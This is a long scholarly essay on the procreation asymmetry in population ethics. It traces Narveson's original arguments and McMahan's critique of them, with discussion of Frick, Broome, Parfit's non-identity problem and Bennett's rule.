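# Narveson and McMahan on the procreation asymmetry: the original arguments and what they imply about human extinction

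## The asymmetry, the slogan and the papers they come from

The procreation asymmetry is a view in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Suppose one couple knows that any child they had would inherit a painful disease and suffer from it all its life, with little to make up for the pain. Another couple knows that any child they had would be happy. Nobody else would be better or worse off whatever the couples decide. Most people think that the first couple must not have the child, but that the second couple may choose either way.

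So misery seems to count against creating a person, while happiness does not count in favour. Anyone who gives weight to a child's future pain before the child exists needs to explain why the child's future pleasure should have no weight.

Jan Narveson, who defended the view, is an emeritus professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada and has written seven books, including *The Libertarian Idea* (1988), according to Liberty Fund's *Jan Narveson*. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford who earlier taught at Rutgers, named the view "the Asymmetry" in a 1981 paper. His *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (2009) describes that paper as his first published one. McMahan found the view compelling but thought Narveson's defence of it failed.

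### Two claims and a slogan

The asymmetry is a pair of claims:

1. If a person would be miserable, that is a strong moral reason not to create that person.
2. If a person would be happy, that is no moral reason, or only a weak one, to create that person.

The hedge in the second claim goes back to McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981). *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick's 2014 Harvard dissertation defending the asymmetry, treats the hedged version as a separate, weaker view. It argues mainly for the stronger view that a life's being happy gives us no reason at all to create it.

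Someone can hold either claim without the other. Pummer (2016), in *Adding Happy People*, accepts the first and rejects the second: he thinks it would be wrong not to push a button that would create billions of happy people on Eden-like planets without making anyone worse off. Frick reports that nearly all opponents of the asymmetry also accept the first claim and reject the second. The reverse is rarer. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, attributes to the philosopher David Heyd the view that only people who are actual at some time matter morally, and that there can therefore be no moral reason against creating a person, however miserable. By the same reasoning, a merely possible happy child has no claim on anyone either. McMahan finds it impossible to believe that there is no moral reason against creating a child who would spend decades in agony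 with no way out.

Narveson's slogan is "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Frick used it for the title of his defence of the whole asymmetry, but the slogan covers only the second claim, which on its own is the neutrality claim. Its first half is about people who exist anyway, and its second half is about adding happy people. It does not address creating miserable people, so someone who saw nothing wrong with the first couple having their child could endorse it without contradiction.

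In his half of Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994), the Oxford philosopher John Broome quoted the slogan and added a qualification it lacked, that creating a person is neutral only if the person's life would be good. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this "the intuition of neutrality" and says it covers a range of lives. Bad lives fall below the range, and some people think an extremely good life lies above it, so that adding such a life would be good.

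Philosophers mostly rely on their own intuitions to judge how widely people hold these views. McMahan ascribes the asymmetry to most people, "or at least most secular people in the West", and cites no poll. Broome has better evidence, because it concerns what people do. When a government makes its roads safer, the people it saves go on to have descendants. If the wellbeing of all these descendants counted, it would usually far exceed that of the people saved. Economists often value road safety, but Broome did not know of any who had included the descendants. He takes this to show how deep the intuition goes, though economists may leave descendants out partly because the effect on them is so hard to calculate.

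### The objection Narveson set out to answer

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge acts by how they affect happiness and misery. Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) begins with an objection that was common among utilitarianism's critics by the 1960s. They argued that if utilitarianism is correct, we must have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be more happy than miserable. Hardly anyone believes we have such an obligation, so the critics concluded that the theory must be wrong. Narveson, who thought of himself as a utilitarian at the time, detected "a certain air of sophistry" in this argument.

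Whether utilitarianism favors adding a person depends on which version the critic has in mind. On the Total View, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness. Ten people at level 8 have a total of 80, and adding an eleventh at level 3 raises it to 83, which is an improvement. McMahan points out that this view also implies that expanding a population can be better even if everyone ends up worse off (thirty people at level 3 have a total of 90), and that staying childless will normally be wrong. On the Average View, the best outcome is the one with the most happiness per person. Adding the same eleventh person makes the outcome worse because it lowers the average from 8 to about 7.5.

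The asymmetry fits neither the Total View nor the Average View. The Total View gives equal weight to a unit of happiness and a unit of misery, whoever has it. On the Average View, whether it is good to have a child depends on how well everyone else is doing, which gives strange results when everyone is miserable. If ten people all live at minus 8, adding an eleventh at minus 3 raises the average, even though the newcomer is miserable too.

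These numbers depend on a zero point. A life worth living is good, on balance, for the person who lives it, such as the life of a woman with bad knees, close friends and work she enjoys. A life "worth not living", like the one the first couple's child would have, is worse than no life at all. Some lives fall between the two. A life spent entirely in a coma is not worth living, as Frick notes, but a life of unrelieved suffering is worse. In this literature, "happy" and "miserable" are shorthand for lives above and below zero, and using them doesn't commit anyone to the view that only pleasure makes a life good.

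Narveson first divided the effects of having a child into direct and indirect. The direct effects are the child's own happiness or misery, and the indirect effects are those on everyone else. In his example, if a couple's son would bring peace to the world, the peace is an indirect effect and the son's enjoyment of his own life is a direct one. The asymmetry concerns only direct effects, so it does not bear on one couple's reason to have a child they long for, or another couple's reason not to have a child who would burden the public. Narveson suspected that the stock objection seemed plausible because it mixed the two kinds of effect. Since world peace is a good reason to have a son, it is easy to assume that the son's own happiness would be one too.

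Narveson's answer rests on what philosophers now call the person-affecting idea. Derek Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976) contrasts an "impersonal" principle, that we ought to increase happiness, with a "person-affecting" one, that it is better to do what affects people for the better. Curing somebody's migraine satisfies both. Conceiving a happy child satisfies the first, since the world then contains more happiness, but it seems to fail the second, since the child is no better off than it was before or would otherwise have been. Parfit thought Narveson preferred the person-affecting principle partly because the impersonal one leads to some version of the Total View, which Narveson found repugnant. The person-affecting principle avoids that view only if conceiving a person cannot affect that person for the better, and Parfit warned that people could challenge this.

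### Duty, reason and value

People who say that the second couple may do as they please might mean only that the couple have no duty to have the child. They might mean, more strongly, that the child's happiness is no moral reason to have it, not even one that the couple's other plans could outweigh. Or they might be judging outcomes rather than acts, and mean that a world with the extra happy child is no better than a world without it.

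A person can have a moral reason to do something without having a duty to do it. A healthy man, for example, has a moral reason to give a kidney to a stranger, but few would say he has a duty to. Somebody could likewise think that the happiness of the second couple's child counts for something and that the couple are still free to stay childless. The ordinary verdict on the second couple therefore supports the claim about duty but leaves the claim about reasons open. Broome thinks the common intuition goes further. On his account, people suppose that the couple have no such reason at all, rather than one outweighed by their own good. He is reporting how the case strikes him and others like him, and Pummer, for one, does not share the intuition.

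Narveson wrote mostly about duties in 1967, and Broome remarks that many of his arguments concern what we ought to do rather than what is better. But Narveson also concludes at one point that there is "no moral reason" to bring the happy child into existence, and on the last page he asks whether a universe with people in it would be morally better than an empty one, which is a question about value. McMahan put his version in terms of reasons. Frick distinguishes a normative asymmetry, about reasons, from an evaluative one, about how good the resulting world is. Consequentialists, who derive what people ought to do from the goodness of outcomes, tend to use the evaluative version. Frick instead derives the evaluative asymmetry from the normative one.

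The choice matters, because some objections tell against one reading and leave another untouched. Broome gives an example with three possible outcomes, in all of which everyone who already exists fares the same:

| Outcome | The extra child |
|---|---|
| A | never exists |
| B | lives at level 1 |
| C | lives at level 2 |

The child's life is good in both B and C. If adding a happy child is neutral, in the sense that the outcomes with and without the child are equally good, then B and C are each as good as A, and so as good as each other. But C is plainly better than B, since it is better for the child and no worse for anyone else. Neutrality therefore leads to a contradiction when it is understood as this claim about value.

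It does not when taken as a claim about duty. The couple may remain childless, or they may have the child and give it the life at level 2, but they may not choose B when C is open to them. Broome then tried looser senses of "neutral" and concluded that we must reject neutrality as a claim about goodness, though he allowed that it may be defensible as a claim about what we ought to do.

### From *Mind* to *Ethics*

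Narveson's eleven-page paper appeared in the January 1967 issue of *Mind*. He returned to the subject in *Moral problems of population*, published in *The Monist* in 1973. Michael Bayles reprinted that paper in 1976 in *Ethics and Population*, which also contains Parfit's criticisms. Narveson published his revised theory in 1978 in *Obligations to Future Generations*, a volume of eleven essays edited by R. I. Sikora and Brian Barry. McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory*, published in *Ethics* in October 1981, is a thirty-two-page review of that volume. Roberts's *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) is a reply to McMahan's case against the asymmetry and to his explanation of why human extinction would be bad.

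The slogan comes from the *Monist* paper, where Pummer places it on page 80, and does not appear in the 1967 *Mind* paper. A reader might naturally look for it in *Mind*, because Narveson's *Population and Having Children Now* (2017) sums up the main point of the 1967 paper in almost the same words: utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to making happy people.

Narveson certainly had the idea in 1967, and in one respect his paper from that year goes further than the phrase that made him famous. He wrote that direct effects "can only give rise to the duty not to have children" and never to a duty to have them. This claim about duties covers both couples and states the whole asymmetry, fourteen years before McMahan named it.

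## Narveson's argument that happiness gives no duty to create people

In 1967 Narveson argued separately for the two halves of the asymmetry, because his reasoning about happy children could also rule out any duty not to have miserable ones.

### On whose account?

Narveson's argument depends on his view that a duty is something others may constrain you to do whether you like it or not. Your liking something therefore can't make it your duty. Utilitarianism doesn't oblige people who like jam to eat it, for example. Narveson reads the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill as holding that duties arise only from the effects of our acts on other people. So for every duty, it must be possible to say whose happiness is at stake, and if nobody's is, we may do as we please.

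The argument also depends on how he reads the classical formula, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". He says the stock objection assumes the Total View, which Bentham and Mill did not hold. Their formula doesn't require making the number of people as great as possible. Narveson restates it as "everyone should be as happy as possible", and then puts that into the form logicians use for statements about everyone: if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. A rule of this form doesn't require us to create more people. Similarly, if every guest at a party should have a chair, the host can find enough chairs or keep the guest list short, but never has to invite anyone just to seat them.

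Narveson argues that the duty can't arise on account of the child who would be born. Suppose a couple reason that Hiram Jones would be happy if he were born, so he ought to be born. If the name refers to somebody, that person is born at some time and there is nothing left to decide. If it refers to nobody, the sentence isn't about anyone. Hitler's mother could ask whether to spank Adolf, but before she conceived him she couldn't ask whether to give birth to him in particular. This point about names supports Narveson's view less than it seems to, because it applies equally to "Hiram Jones ought not to be born", and he wants to keep a duty not to have miserable children. Parents can also avoid the problem by using a description, such as "a child of ours".

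Narveson's argument depends mainly on the claim that being born doesn't make a child happier. "Happier" compares two conditions, and before the birth there was no child to be in any condition. Nor is there an unborn version of the child who fared worse. Narveson understands utilitarians to care about an act only if it raises or lowers somebody's happiness. Leaving indirect effects aside, the birth makes nobody else happier either, so he concludes that there is no moral reason to have the child.

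### The king of Fervia

Narveson uses a story about a country called Fervia to answer the objection that the birth does increase the general happiness, because it raises the average. Fervia's king announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian who heard the announcement is any happier. By "Fervians", the king meant only the existing population when he made the promise, but he included the Martians when he claimed to have kept it.

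Nine people at level 1 have a total of 9 and an average of 1. Adding a newcomer at level 2 raises the total to 11 and the average to 1.1. Nobody has gained from this increase, since the nine are still at level 1 and the newcomer did not rise to level 2 from a lower level.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that a happy baby makes the rest of us happier on average. It is less effective against the Total View, whose defenders don't need to claim that anyone has gained. They say that the world now contains 11 units of happiness instead of 9. They can also reject the king's reasoning and still favor having the child. The Martians were just as happy before they became Fervians, so moving the border adds no happiness to the universe, whereas the birth adds two units.

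### Smart's two universes

Narveson expected this answer because the prominent utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had already given it. In 1961, Smart asked whether a humane person would be indifferent between a universe of one million happy beings and a universe of two million equally happy beings. He preferred the second, but admitted that he did not know how to argue with someone who disagreed.

Narveson thinks Smart had no argument because the preference for a larger population is a matter of taste. People may like large populations, just as they may like having children around, but liking something doesn't create a duty to produce it. Narveson allows that a larger population can be better for its members, since it takes a fair number of people to run an industrial economy or keep concert halls open, but Smart's example excludes such indirect effects.

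He also argues that we have no duty to multiply our duties. Moral reasons presuppose people who can benefit or suffer, so adding people adds occasions for duty. Similarly, a person who makes no promises has not violated the duty to keep them, and nobody infers from that duty that we must make as many promises as possible.

Narveson then imagines a universe in which everyone is perfectly happy through their own efforts and nobody needs help. If more occasions for doing good made a universe better, this one would be worse than a universe containing people whose suffering others could relieve. That conclusion would be absurd, but Smart isn't committed to it. Smart preferred the universe with the second million people for its extra happiness and said nothing about extra opportunities to help. Calling that preference a taste only restates Narveson's position, since the dispute is over whether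 the second million's happiness matters morally.

The promise analogy is more useful to Narveson because it offers a familiar case in which we have a duty once something exists but no duty to create it. He still needs a reason to think that happiness works the same way.

### Why misery is different

Narveson accepts that if a child can't be happier for having been born, it can't be more miserable for it either. So far, then, his argument leaves a couple whose child would inherit a painful disease as free to have it as a couple whose child would be happy. McMahan later charged that the theory could explain only the second claim of the asymmetry. To support the first claim, Narveson turns to the logic of general duties.

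The duty to relieve suffering is that, for every person, if that person is suffering, we should reduce the suffering. In logic, "every F is G" is equivalent to "everything is either not F or G", so we fulfil the duty if nobody is suffering, or if somebody is and we help. We break it only if somebody exists who suffers and whom we have failed to help. Narveson's general point is that breaking a duty requires a truth of the form "there is someone who…", and fulfilling a duty doesn't.

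If Jones has no son, he isn't failing to make his son happy, so he breaks no duty. If the Smiths knowingly have a child with a painful hereditary disease, they break the duty to prevent and relieve suffering, because they could have prevented the child's misery by not having the child. They can see this in advance, so they ought not to have the child. Parents in a slum may also break the duty not to inflict suffering, by underfeeding the child and exposing it to disease, although on Narveson's view the birth itself inflicts nothing. Similarly, a host breaks the rule about chairs by inviting another guest when no chairs are left, but not by inviting no one when there are chairs to spare.

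The logic is correct, but it produces an asymmetry only if the duties already have the form "if someone exists, then…". A defender of the Total View starts from a different duty and gets a different result:

| Duty | Couple stay childless, though their child would have been happy | Couple have the happy child | Couple have a child who was bound to be miserable |
|---|---|---|---|
| If anyone is suffering, relieve it | kept | kept | broken |
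| Produce as much happiness as possible | broken | kept | broken |

The second duty doesn't mention any person, so nobody in particular has to exist for the childless couple to break it. We can't determine by logic which of the two duties we have. Parfit also took the dispute to be about this choice in 1976, when he described Narveson's main claim as one about the form a utilitarian principle should take.

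Narveson himself noticed another difficulty. If we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, parents would break it by having any child who would be less happy than possible, which is nearly every child. Even having a boy with a good life but a bad stammer would break it, since his parents could have prevented the shortfall by having no child. Narveson takes this as a strong argument that there is no such duty. But eight pages earlier he had used "everyone should be as happy as possible" to state the classical utilitarianism he was defending. He could say that the earlier sentence describes an ideal and that falling short of an ideal needn't break a duty, but he doesn't explain how an ideal differs from a duty.

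The same problem affects the duty Narveson keeps, which is to prevent suffering. Every child suffers at some point, so if parents break this duty whenever their child suffers and they could have prevented it by not conceiving, all parents break it. Narveson's examples suggest that he means lives that are miserable on the whole, and a duty restricted to such lives would avoid the problem. But then the duty itself already treats misery and happiness differently, and the argument only makes that difference explicit.

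### For people's sake

Narveson says more about the moral outlook behind this argument in his 1973 paper in *The Monist*, which Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) quote at length in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, a Swedish study of the ethics of energy use. Morality, Narveson writes, "has to do with how we treat whatever people there are". If we decide against having a happy child, the child misses nothing, though others might have enjoyed its company. If we do have the child, its welfare counts as much as anyone's. There is no objection to having it, because we could carry out our duties to it. If we couldn't carry out our duties to a child, we ought to avoid conceiving it. The principle that we shouldn't take on duties we will be unable to fulfil is simpler than the 1967 version.

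Narveson thinks we should make people happier "because they are people and that is the way people should be treated", not because happiness is a valuable substance that we should stock the world with. He calls it a matter of taste whether someone prefers a world of rugged mountains with a small, hardy population or a world full of varied cities, even though the second has more happiness in it. He finds it repulsive to think that America is a happier country than Canada because it has more people.

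Arrhenius and Bykvist test Narveson's view with a case about Adam and Eve. The pair can live alone and be very well off, or share the world with an enormous happy population and be slightly worse off. Narveson summed up his theory in three principles in 1978, and these imply that the pair should stay alone, because newcomers must not come at the expense of people who exist anyway. Arrhenius and Bykvist find this hard to believe, but expect Narveson would accept it.

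In their other version, Adam and Eve lose nothing. They would live alongside a billion billion people as happy as themselves and one person who is slightly unhappy. The theory still favours Adam and Eve living alone, because the one unhappy life counts against the larger population and none of the happy lives counts for it. This conclusion is harder to accept, and it comes from applying both claims of the asymmetry to a whole population, not from protecting the comfort of those already there. A defender could reply that happy lives can make up for an unhappy one even though they give us no reason to create them. But it is hard to see how Narveson could say this, since the others' happiness does nothing for the unhappy person.

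### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick developed the promise analogy into a full theory, first in his dissertation and then in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He rejects the assumption that we should respond to anything valuable by bringing about as much of it as possible. If it were true, any reason to make existing people better off in some respect would also be a reason to create new people who were well off in that respect. Hardly anyone believes this about justice. We have reason to treat one another justly, but no reason to have children so that more people will do so.

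Frick then argues that well-being is like justice here. People's well-being matters because the people themselves matter, and a person matters because of her features, such as being able to choose her own ends. Someone who never exists has no features. So if we never create her, her lack of happiness is no cause for moral concern, and her possible happiness was no reason to create her.

For the claim about misery, Frick returns to promises. If I promise to walk your dog tomorrow, I will either keep or break that promise. If I don't promise, nothing I do tomorrow counts as either. Knowing that I'll be out of town gives me a reason not to promise, but knowing that I'll be free gives me no reason to promise. Similarly, creating a person brings a standard into force, which the person's life meets if it is worth living and fails if it isn't.

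On Frick's wording, I have a reason now to make this whole conditional true: if I create a person, her life is worth living. If I instead acquired a reason to see that her life is worth living only by creating her, it would come too late to count against creating her. I can comply with Frick's reason by giving someone a life worth living or by creating nobody. If a child would have an incurable disease that made its life miserable whatever I did, I could comply only by not creating it, so I have a reason not to create it.

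Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, notes that Frick's view resembles the conditional duties Narveson proposed in 1967. One advantage of Frick's version is that it sets the standard at a life worth living, so a toothache alone doesn't violate it. Another is that Frick argues for the conditional form, which Narveson took for granted.

The main objection is that people are not enough like promises. Aaron points out that if you were going to bring a friend cookies anyway, promising to do so first would usually do no more good. Breaking a promise is bad, but making and keeping one is normally neutral, so even someone who wants as much good in the world as possible has no reason to make extra promises. A happy life, however, contains a great deal that is good for the person living it. Someone who holds the Total View can therefore accept everything Frick says about promises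 without changing their view about children. The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar point in *Against Conditional Beneficence*, and finds the comparison insulting to people because it implies that a human life can go badly enough to count against its existence but never well enough to count in favour.

If the analogy doesn't settle the matter, Frick has to rely on his argument that people who never exist give us no cause for concern. He agrees that he needs it, because his notion of a standard is itself asymmetrical and would otherwise beg the question. Chappell applies the same argument to misery. If a woman who never exists has no features, then we have no reason to welcome the fact that she isn't miserable, and her possible misery was no reason against creating her. Frick answers that she does exist in the world where we create her, and that her misery there gives us an objection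 to that world now. But a happy woman also exists in the world where we create her, and Chappell sees no principled reason why her happiness can't count in its favour.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, likewise conclude that Frick's theory rests on a further asymmetry that he leaves unexplained, and that this in effect reaffirms the asymmetry he set out to explain. These objections leave Frick with a problem much like Narveson's, though they don't show that the asymmetry is false. The conditional form of our reasons yields the asymmetry only if a life can give us reasons against creating it but never reasons to create it.

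### Narveson in 2017

Narveson had given up utilitarianism decades before his 2017 paper. In that paper he still denied that parents benefit a child by creating it, or "confer" life on it, because nobody exists beforehand to receive anything. But he now asked whether a child's good prospects are a good reason to have it, and answered "of course!" He reasoned that the existence of people leading good lives is normally good, and so is a reason, as far as it goes, to create them. He suggested that readers might have misunderstood his earlier papers on this point, but it is hard to find another meaning in his 1967 statement that there was no moral reason to bring the happy child into existence.

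It is less clear how far his view of the reasons themselves had changed. He says good lives should matter to us because parents and benevolent people simply care about them, and because new people usually benefit those around them. In 1967 he had classed the first reason as taste and the second as an indirect effect. Neither supports his further statement in 2017 that a happy life is good "in and of itself", apart from what anyone else feels or gains.

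Narveson still holds that a child's prospective happiness never entitles us to force anyone to have the child. He divides morality into directives that society may enforce by punishment and others that it may back only with praise and blame. In 1967 he had defined duties as acts that people should be constrained to do, so he can keep his old claim that happiness creates no duty, but not his claim that it provides no reason.

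His position on miserable children shifted too. In 1967 he held that parents had a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. In 2017 he argues that bad prospects for the child can't rule out having it, because the child has no earlier condition that its birth could make worse. He thinks parents who have a child they can't support act wrongly, or at least irresponsibly, because of the costs they leave to others. He isn't consistent about this, though. He says in passing that the case is different when parents can foresee a horrible disease that will soon kill the baby, and his summary of the common-sense view includes the condition that a child's life prospects be decent.

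## McMahan's definition of the Asymmetry and his case against its defences

In his 1981 review essay McMahan defined the Asymmetry twice, and the definitions differ over happy lives. On page 100 he wrote that the prospect of a life worth living gives "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to bring someone into existence. On page 109 he dropped the qualification, writing that such a prospect "does not provide a reason" to conceive someone. Anyone who thinks that a happy life counts slightly in favour of creating it accepts the Asymmetry only on the first wording. McMahan later came to hold a view of this kind.

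McMahan remarked in passing that common sense approves of the Asymmetry, but survey experiments cast some doubt on this. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people with neutral lives. On average, they thought that adding one extremely happy person would improve it about as much as adding one extremely unhappy person would worsen it. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, only 15% of respondents thought that a child's expected suffering was relevant to the parents' decision but its expected happiness was not. Neither result is secure. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors invalidate Spears's study. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, points out that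 some of Caviola and colleagues' findings seem contradictory, since people in their other experiments gave suffering more weight than happiness. The 157 Americans were also judging how good a world is, while McMahan's definition concerns reasons to act.

### Three principles and an inconsistency

McMahan's main objection is that Narveson's theory supports only half of the Asymmetry. The theory accepts the person-affecting restriction, which says that where welfare is concerned, only effects on people for better or worse count. It also claims that conceiving a child doesn't affect that child for better or worse. So it gives a couple no reason, for the child's sake, to avoid having a miserable child.

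Narveson had revised his theory in 1978, in his contribution to the volume McMahan was reviewing, and summed it up in three principles:

1. We ought not to add people at the expense of those who exist anyway, even if total happiness would rise.
2. We ought to add a person if the benefit to everyone except the newcomer exceeds the cost to everyone including the newcomer, and no alternative that adds nobody would do better.
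3. Within these limits the decision is up to the prospective parents, except that if they can choose which child to have, they should have the happier one, other things being equal.

The first principle follows from the person-affecting restriction. The second is meant to bring in the Asymmetry. If a child's life would go badly, its misery enters the sum as a cost, but if the life would go well, its happiness stays out of the sum. (McMahan notes that the principle says this only if we read its "if" as "if and only if".)

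If "cost to the newcomer" means that coming to exist can harm the newcomer, it contradicts Narveson's statement in the same essay that conception is neither a benefit nor a harm. If it means only that the world would contain more misery, Narveson is counting misery impersonally and has given up the restriction. Either way, the second principle is inconsistent with the theory that is supposed to support it.

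### The woman who could wait

The third principle answers a different objection, which Parfit had raised against Narveson in 1976. A woman who wants to become pregnant learns that she has an illness that will give any child she conceives now a disability. If she waits two months, the illness will have passed and she will conceive a healthy child. She seems to have a good reason to wait. But if she goes ahead, her child can't truly say, "If my mother had waited, I would have been healthy." A child conceived two months later would have grown from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been a different child.

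Parfit supposes that the disabled child's life is still well worth living. Conceiving the child now therefore does it no harm, because it could have had no other life. He compares the case to removing a man's leg to save his life, which doesn't harm him in any morally relevant sense. Parfit admits that the woman's choice might still be wrong on a person-affecting principle because of its effects on her husband or her other children, but he warns that such side effects can also favour her choice.

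He shows this with a choice between two social policies, Short Term and Long Term. Under the Short Term Policy, the quality of life is slightly higher for the next three generations, lower for the fourth, and much lower for several generations after that. The policies also affect whom people marry and when they conceive, so the members of the fourth and later generations would never have been born under the Long Term Policy. The Short Term Policy is therefore worse for none of them. Since it benefits people alive now, a person-affecting principle implies that we should choose it. Parfit thought this indefensible because the principle gives no weight to the distant future, even if how much weight it deserves is debatable.

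Philosophers now call this the non-identity problem, though McMahan, following Parfit, called it the Identity Problem. Thomas Schwartz, another contributor to the 1978 volume, accepted its conclusion and argued that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the distant future. McMahan thought most people would rather give up Schwartz's premise that every obligation must be owed to somebody than accept that conclusion.

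Narveson tried to avoid the conclusion with his third principle, which requires the woman to wait. He conceded that if she doesn't, no existing person is worse off than they might have been. But he replied that one person is worse off than *another* might have been. This is true, but McMahan couldn't see how it helps a theory concerned with effects on particular people. Parfit had already considered a similar device, treating all the children a woman might have as if they were one child, and thought it seemed "a cheat".

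The third principle also gives no clear answer when the choice is between groups. Suppose planners can bring about either a thousand people at level 5 or a hundred different people at level 20. The first group has more happiness in total and the second has more per person, so it is unclear which is "the happier one". McMahan thought Narveson could not choose by the average, because he had accepted Parfit's objection to the Average View. Arrhenius and Bykvist disagree, because that objection concerned averaging over everyone, not just over the newcomers. But they add that averaging over newcomers brings back familiar problems, such as preferring a tiny population to a huge one whose members are almost as happy.

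### Someone who could complain

McMahan suspected that Narveson had been relying on an unstated idea, that an act can't be wrong unless there is a complainant, an actual person, present or future, for whom it is worse. Evidence for this comes from Narveson's explanation of why we need not have a happy child. His theory should have led him to say that having the child would not make it better off, but he said instead that if we don't have the child it will not be worse off, "because it won't be at all". The idea is also close to Narveson's 1967 argument from the logical form of duties, on which we break a duty only if there is somebody we have failed.

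With this requirement in place, Narveson no longer needs to deny that conception can benefit or harm. Both halves of the Asymmetry follow even if it can do both, because nobody has a complaint when a couple don't have a happy child, whereas a couple who have a miserable child create someone who does.

Narveson's own formula, that duties must always be duties to someone, would not give this result. If a couple do their duty by not having a miserable child, there is no child to whom they owed it. Narveson instead needs the claim that *breaking* a duty always wrongs someone.

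McMahan took from Parfit a distinction between two senses of "worse for people". On the narrow version of the person-affecting restriction, an act is worse for people only if someone who exists or will exist is worse off because of it. On the broad version, an act is worse for people if a different act would have benefited people more, even if those who would have benefited never exist. The table shows how the theories treat three choices, ignoring effects on anyone but the child. The narrow and broad columns assume that conception can benefit or harm the child.

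| Is there an objection to… | Narveson's original theory | Narrow version | Broad version | Common sense, as McMahan sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not having a happy child? | no | no | yes | no |
| having a miserable child? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| having a disabled child now rather than a healthy one later? | no | no | yes | yes |

No theory in the table matches the last column. The narrow version supports Narveson's first two principles but not his third, because the disabled child has no complaint. It also permits the Short Term Policy, as the original theory does.

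Arrhenius and Bykvist also object that the appeal to a complainant only restates the Asymmetry and doesn't justify it. They have a point, because when the same people will exist whatever we do, the narrow and broad versions always agree, since anyone who would have gained from another act exists and can complain. The requirement makes a difference only when somebody's existence depends on what we do, so only the disputed cases can support it.

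### Whether conception can benefit anyone

Narveson denied that causing a person to exist can benefit that person because he accepted the comparative view, on which an act benefits or harms a person only if the alternative would have been worse or better for that person. McMahan first repairs this view by having it compare alternatives that are better or worse *for* the person, not just states the person might be in. If it compared only such states, saving a life would benefit nobody, because death is not a state in which one is worse off. On the repaired view, rescuing a drowning man benefits him, since dying would have been worse for him. Conceiving a child still benefits nobody, since there is no one for whom not being conceived is worse.

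McMahan saw two ways to resist. One is to take the point of view of somebody who exists. People are sometimes glad that they were born, or wish that they had not been. Suppose a couple have a daughter who enjoys her life. She may say that never existing would have been worse for her, so her parents benefited her by conceiving her. But if they had not conceived her, that would have been worse for nobody, which suggests that conceiving her could not have been better for her. The comparative view seems to allow both of these contradictory arguments. McMahan found the argument obscure and drew no conclusion from it.

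The other way is to reject the comparative view. Although "better for" involves a comparison, "good for" may not, so a life can be good for the woman who lives it even if never existing would not have been worse for her. Narveson had considered this but decided against it, because it seemed to require placing people who never exist at zero on a scale of happiness, as if they were like someone who feels neither happy nor unhappy. McMahan replied that zero need not describe anyone's condition. It marks a life that is neither better nor worse than no life, and a person who never exists adds no happiness or misery. He claimed to have shown only that Narveson's denial is "not obviously true".

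If conception can benefit people, we need to know by how much. L. W. Sumner, another contributor to the 1978 volume, thought that conception accounts for only a fraction of the happiness in a life, and Narveson agreed. Sumner compared it to a vote. When a candidate wins with exactly the hundred votes needed, each vote is necessary, but none deserves credit for the whole victory. McMahan answered that if one of those voters stays at home, the candidate loses the election entirely. Similarly, a child who is never conceived loses all of its life's happiness. He concluded that conception benefits or harms a person by the full balance of good and bad in that person's life.

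The broad version does not avoid the Total View. On this version, we do best for people by producing the greatest sum of benefits, whoever receives them. If a new person's benefits include everything good in that person's life, the broad version ranks outcomes exactly as the Total View does.

### Bennett's rule

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett defended the Asymmetry with the rule that whether an act is obligatory depends only on the happiness and misery of people who would exist if it were *not* done. If a couple don't conceive a happy child, that child won't exist, so its happiness can't make conceiving it obligatory. If they don't refrain from conceiving a miserable child, that child will exist, so its misery can make refraining obligatory.

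Bennett recommended the rule mainly because he thought it harmless. McMahan replied that it shares the narrow version's structure and its difficulty with the Identity Problem. For example, if Parfit's woman doesn't wait to conceive, the disabled child will exist and the healthy one won't, so under the rule only the disabled child's welfare bears on whether she must wait. That child has a life worth living and would gain nothing from her waiting.

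Bennett's other reason was that happiness must belong to someone. He thought people who regret the absence of a happy child make the mistake of deploring a situation in which "some happiness lacks a person". McMahan replied that, by the same reasoning, when we applaud a couple for not having a miserable child, we seem to welcome a situation in which some misery lacks a person. If the first attitude is a mistake, so is the second, and we could condemn the creation of a miserable child only after it had happened.

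Bennett (1978) answers the last point in *On maximizing happiness*. He says that having a miserable child is wrong because *if* one does it, there will be real misery for an actual person, and we can know this beforehand. But it is equally true that if one has a happy child, there will be real happiness for an actual person. Bennett still needs a reason why only the first fact should guide us, and his rule supplies none, because it was designed to include the first and exclude the second.

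McMahan also considered an appeal to rights. On this view, creating a miserable person violates their right to some minimum level of welfare, while people who never exist have no rights to violate. He thought this coherent but implausible, because a minimum high enough to help with the Identity Problem would count against creating people whose lives are worth living, even when nobody happier could exist in their place.

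McMahan concluded in 1981 that "the Asymmetry remains unsupported". He did not say that it was false, only that its defences had failed. This left open the possibility that we have reasons to create happy people that are as strong as our reasons not to create miserable ones. He added that conceding this possibility would lead straight back to the Total View.

### The later argument for a reason to create happy people

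By 1995 McMahan had an argument against the Asymmetry itself. In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, he begins with its more secure half, the claim that we shouldn't create a miserable person. The natural explanation is that creating such a person harms them. But if creating someone can harm them, it would be arbitrary to deny that it can benefit them. We have a moral reason to benefit people as well as a reason not to harm them, so we have a reason to create people who would be happy.

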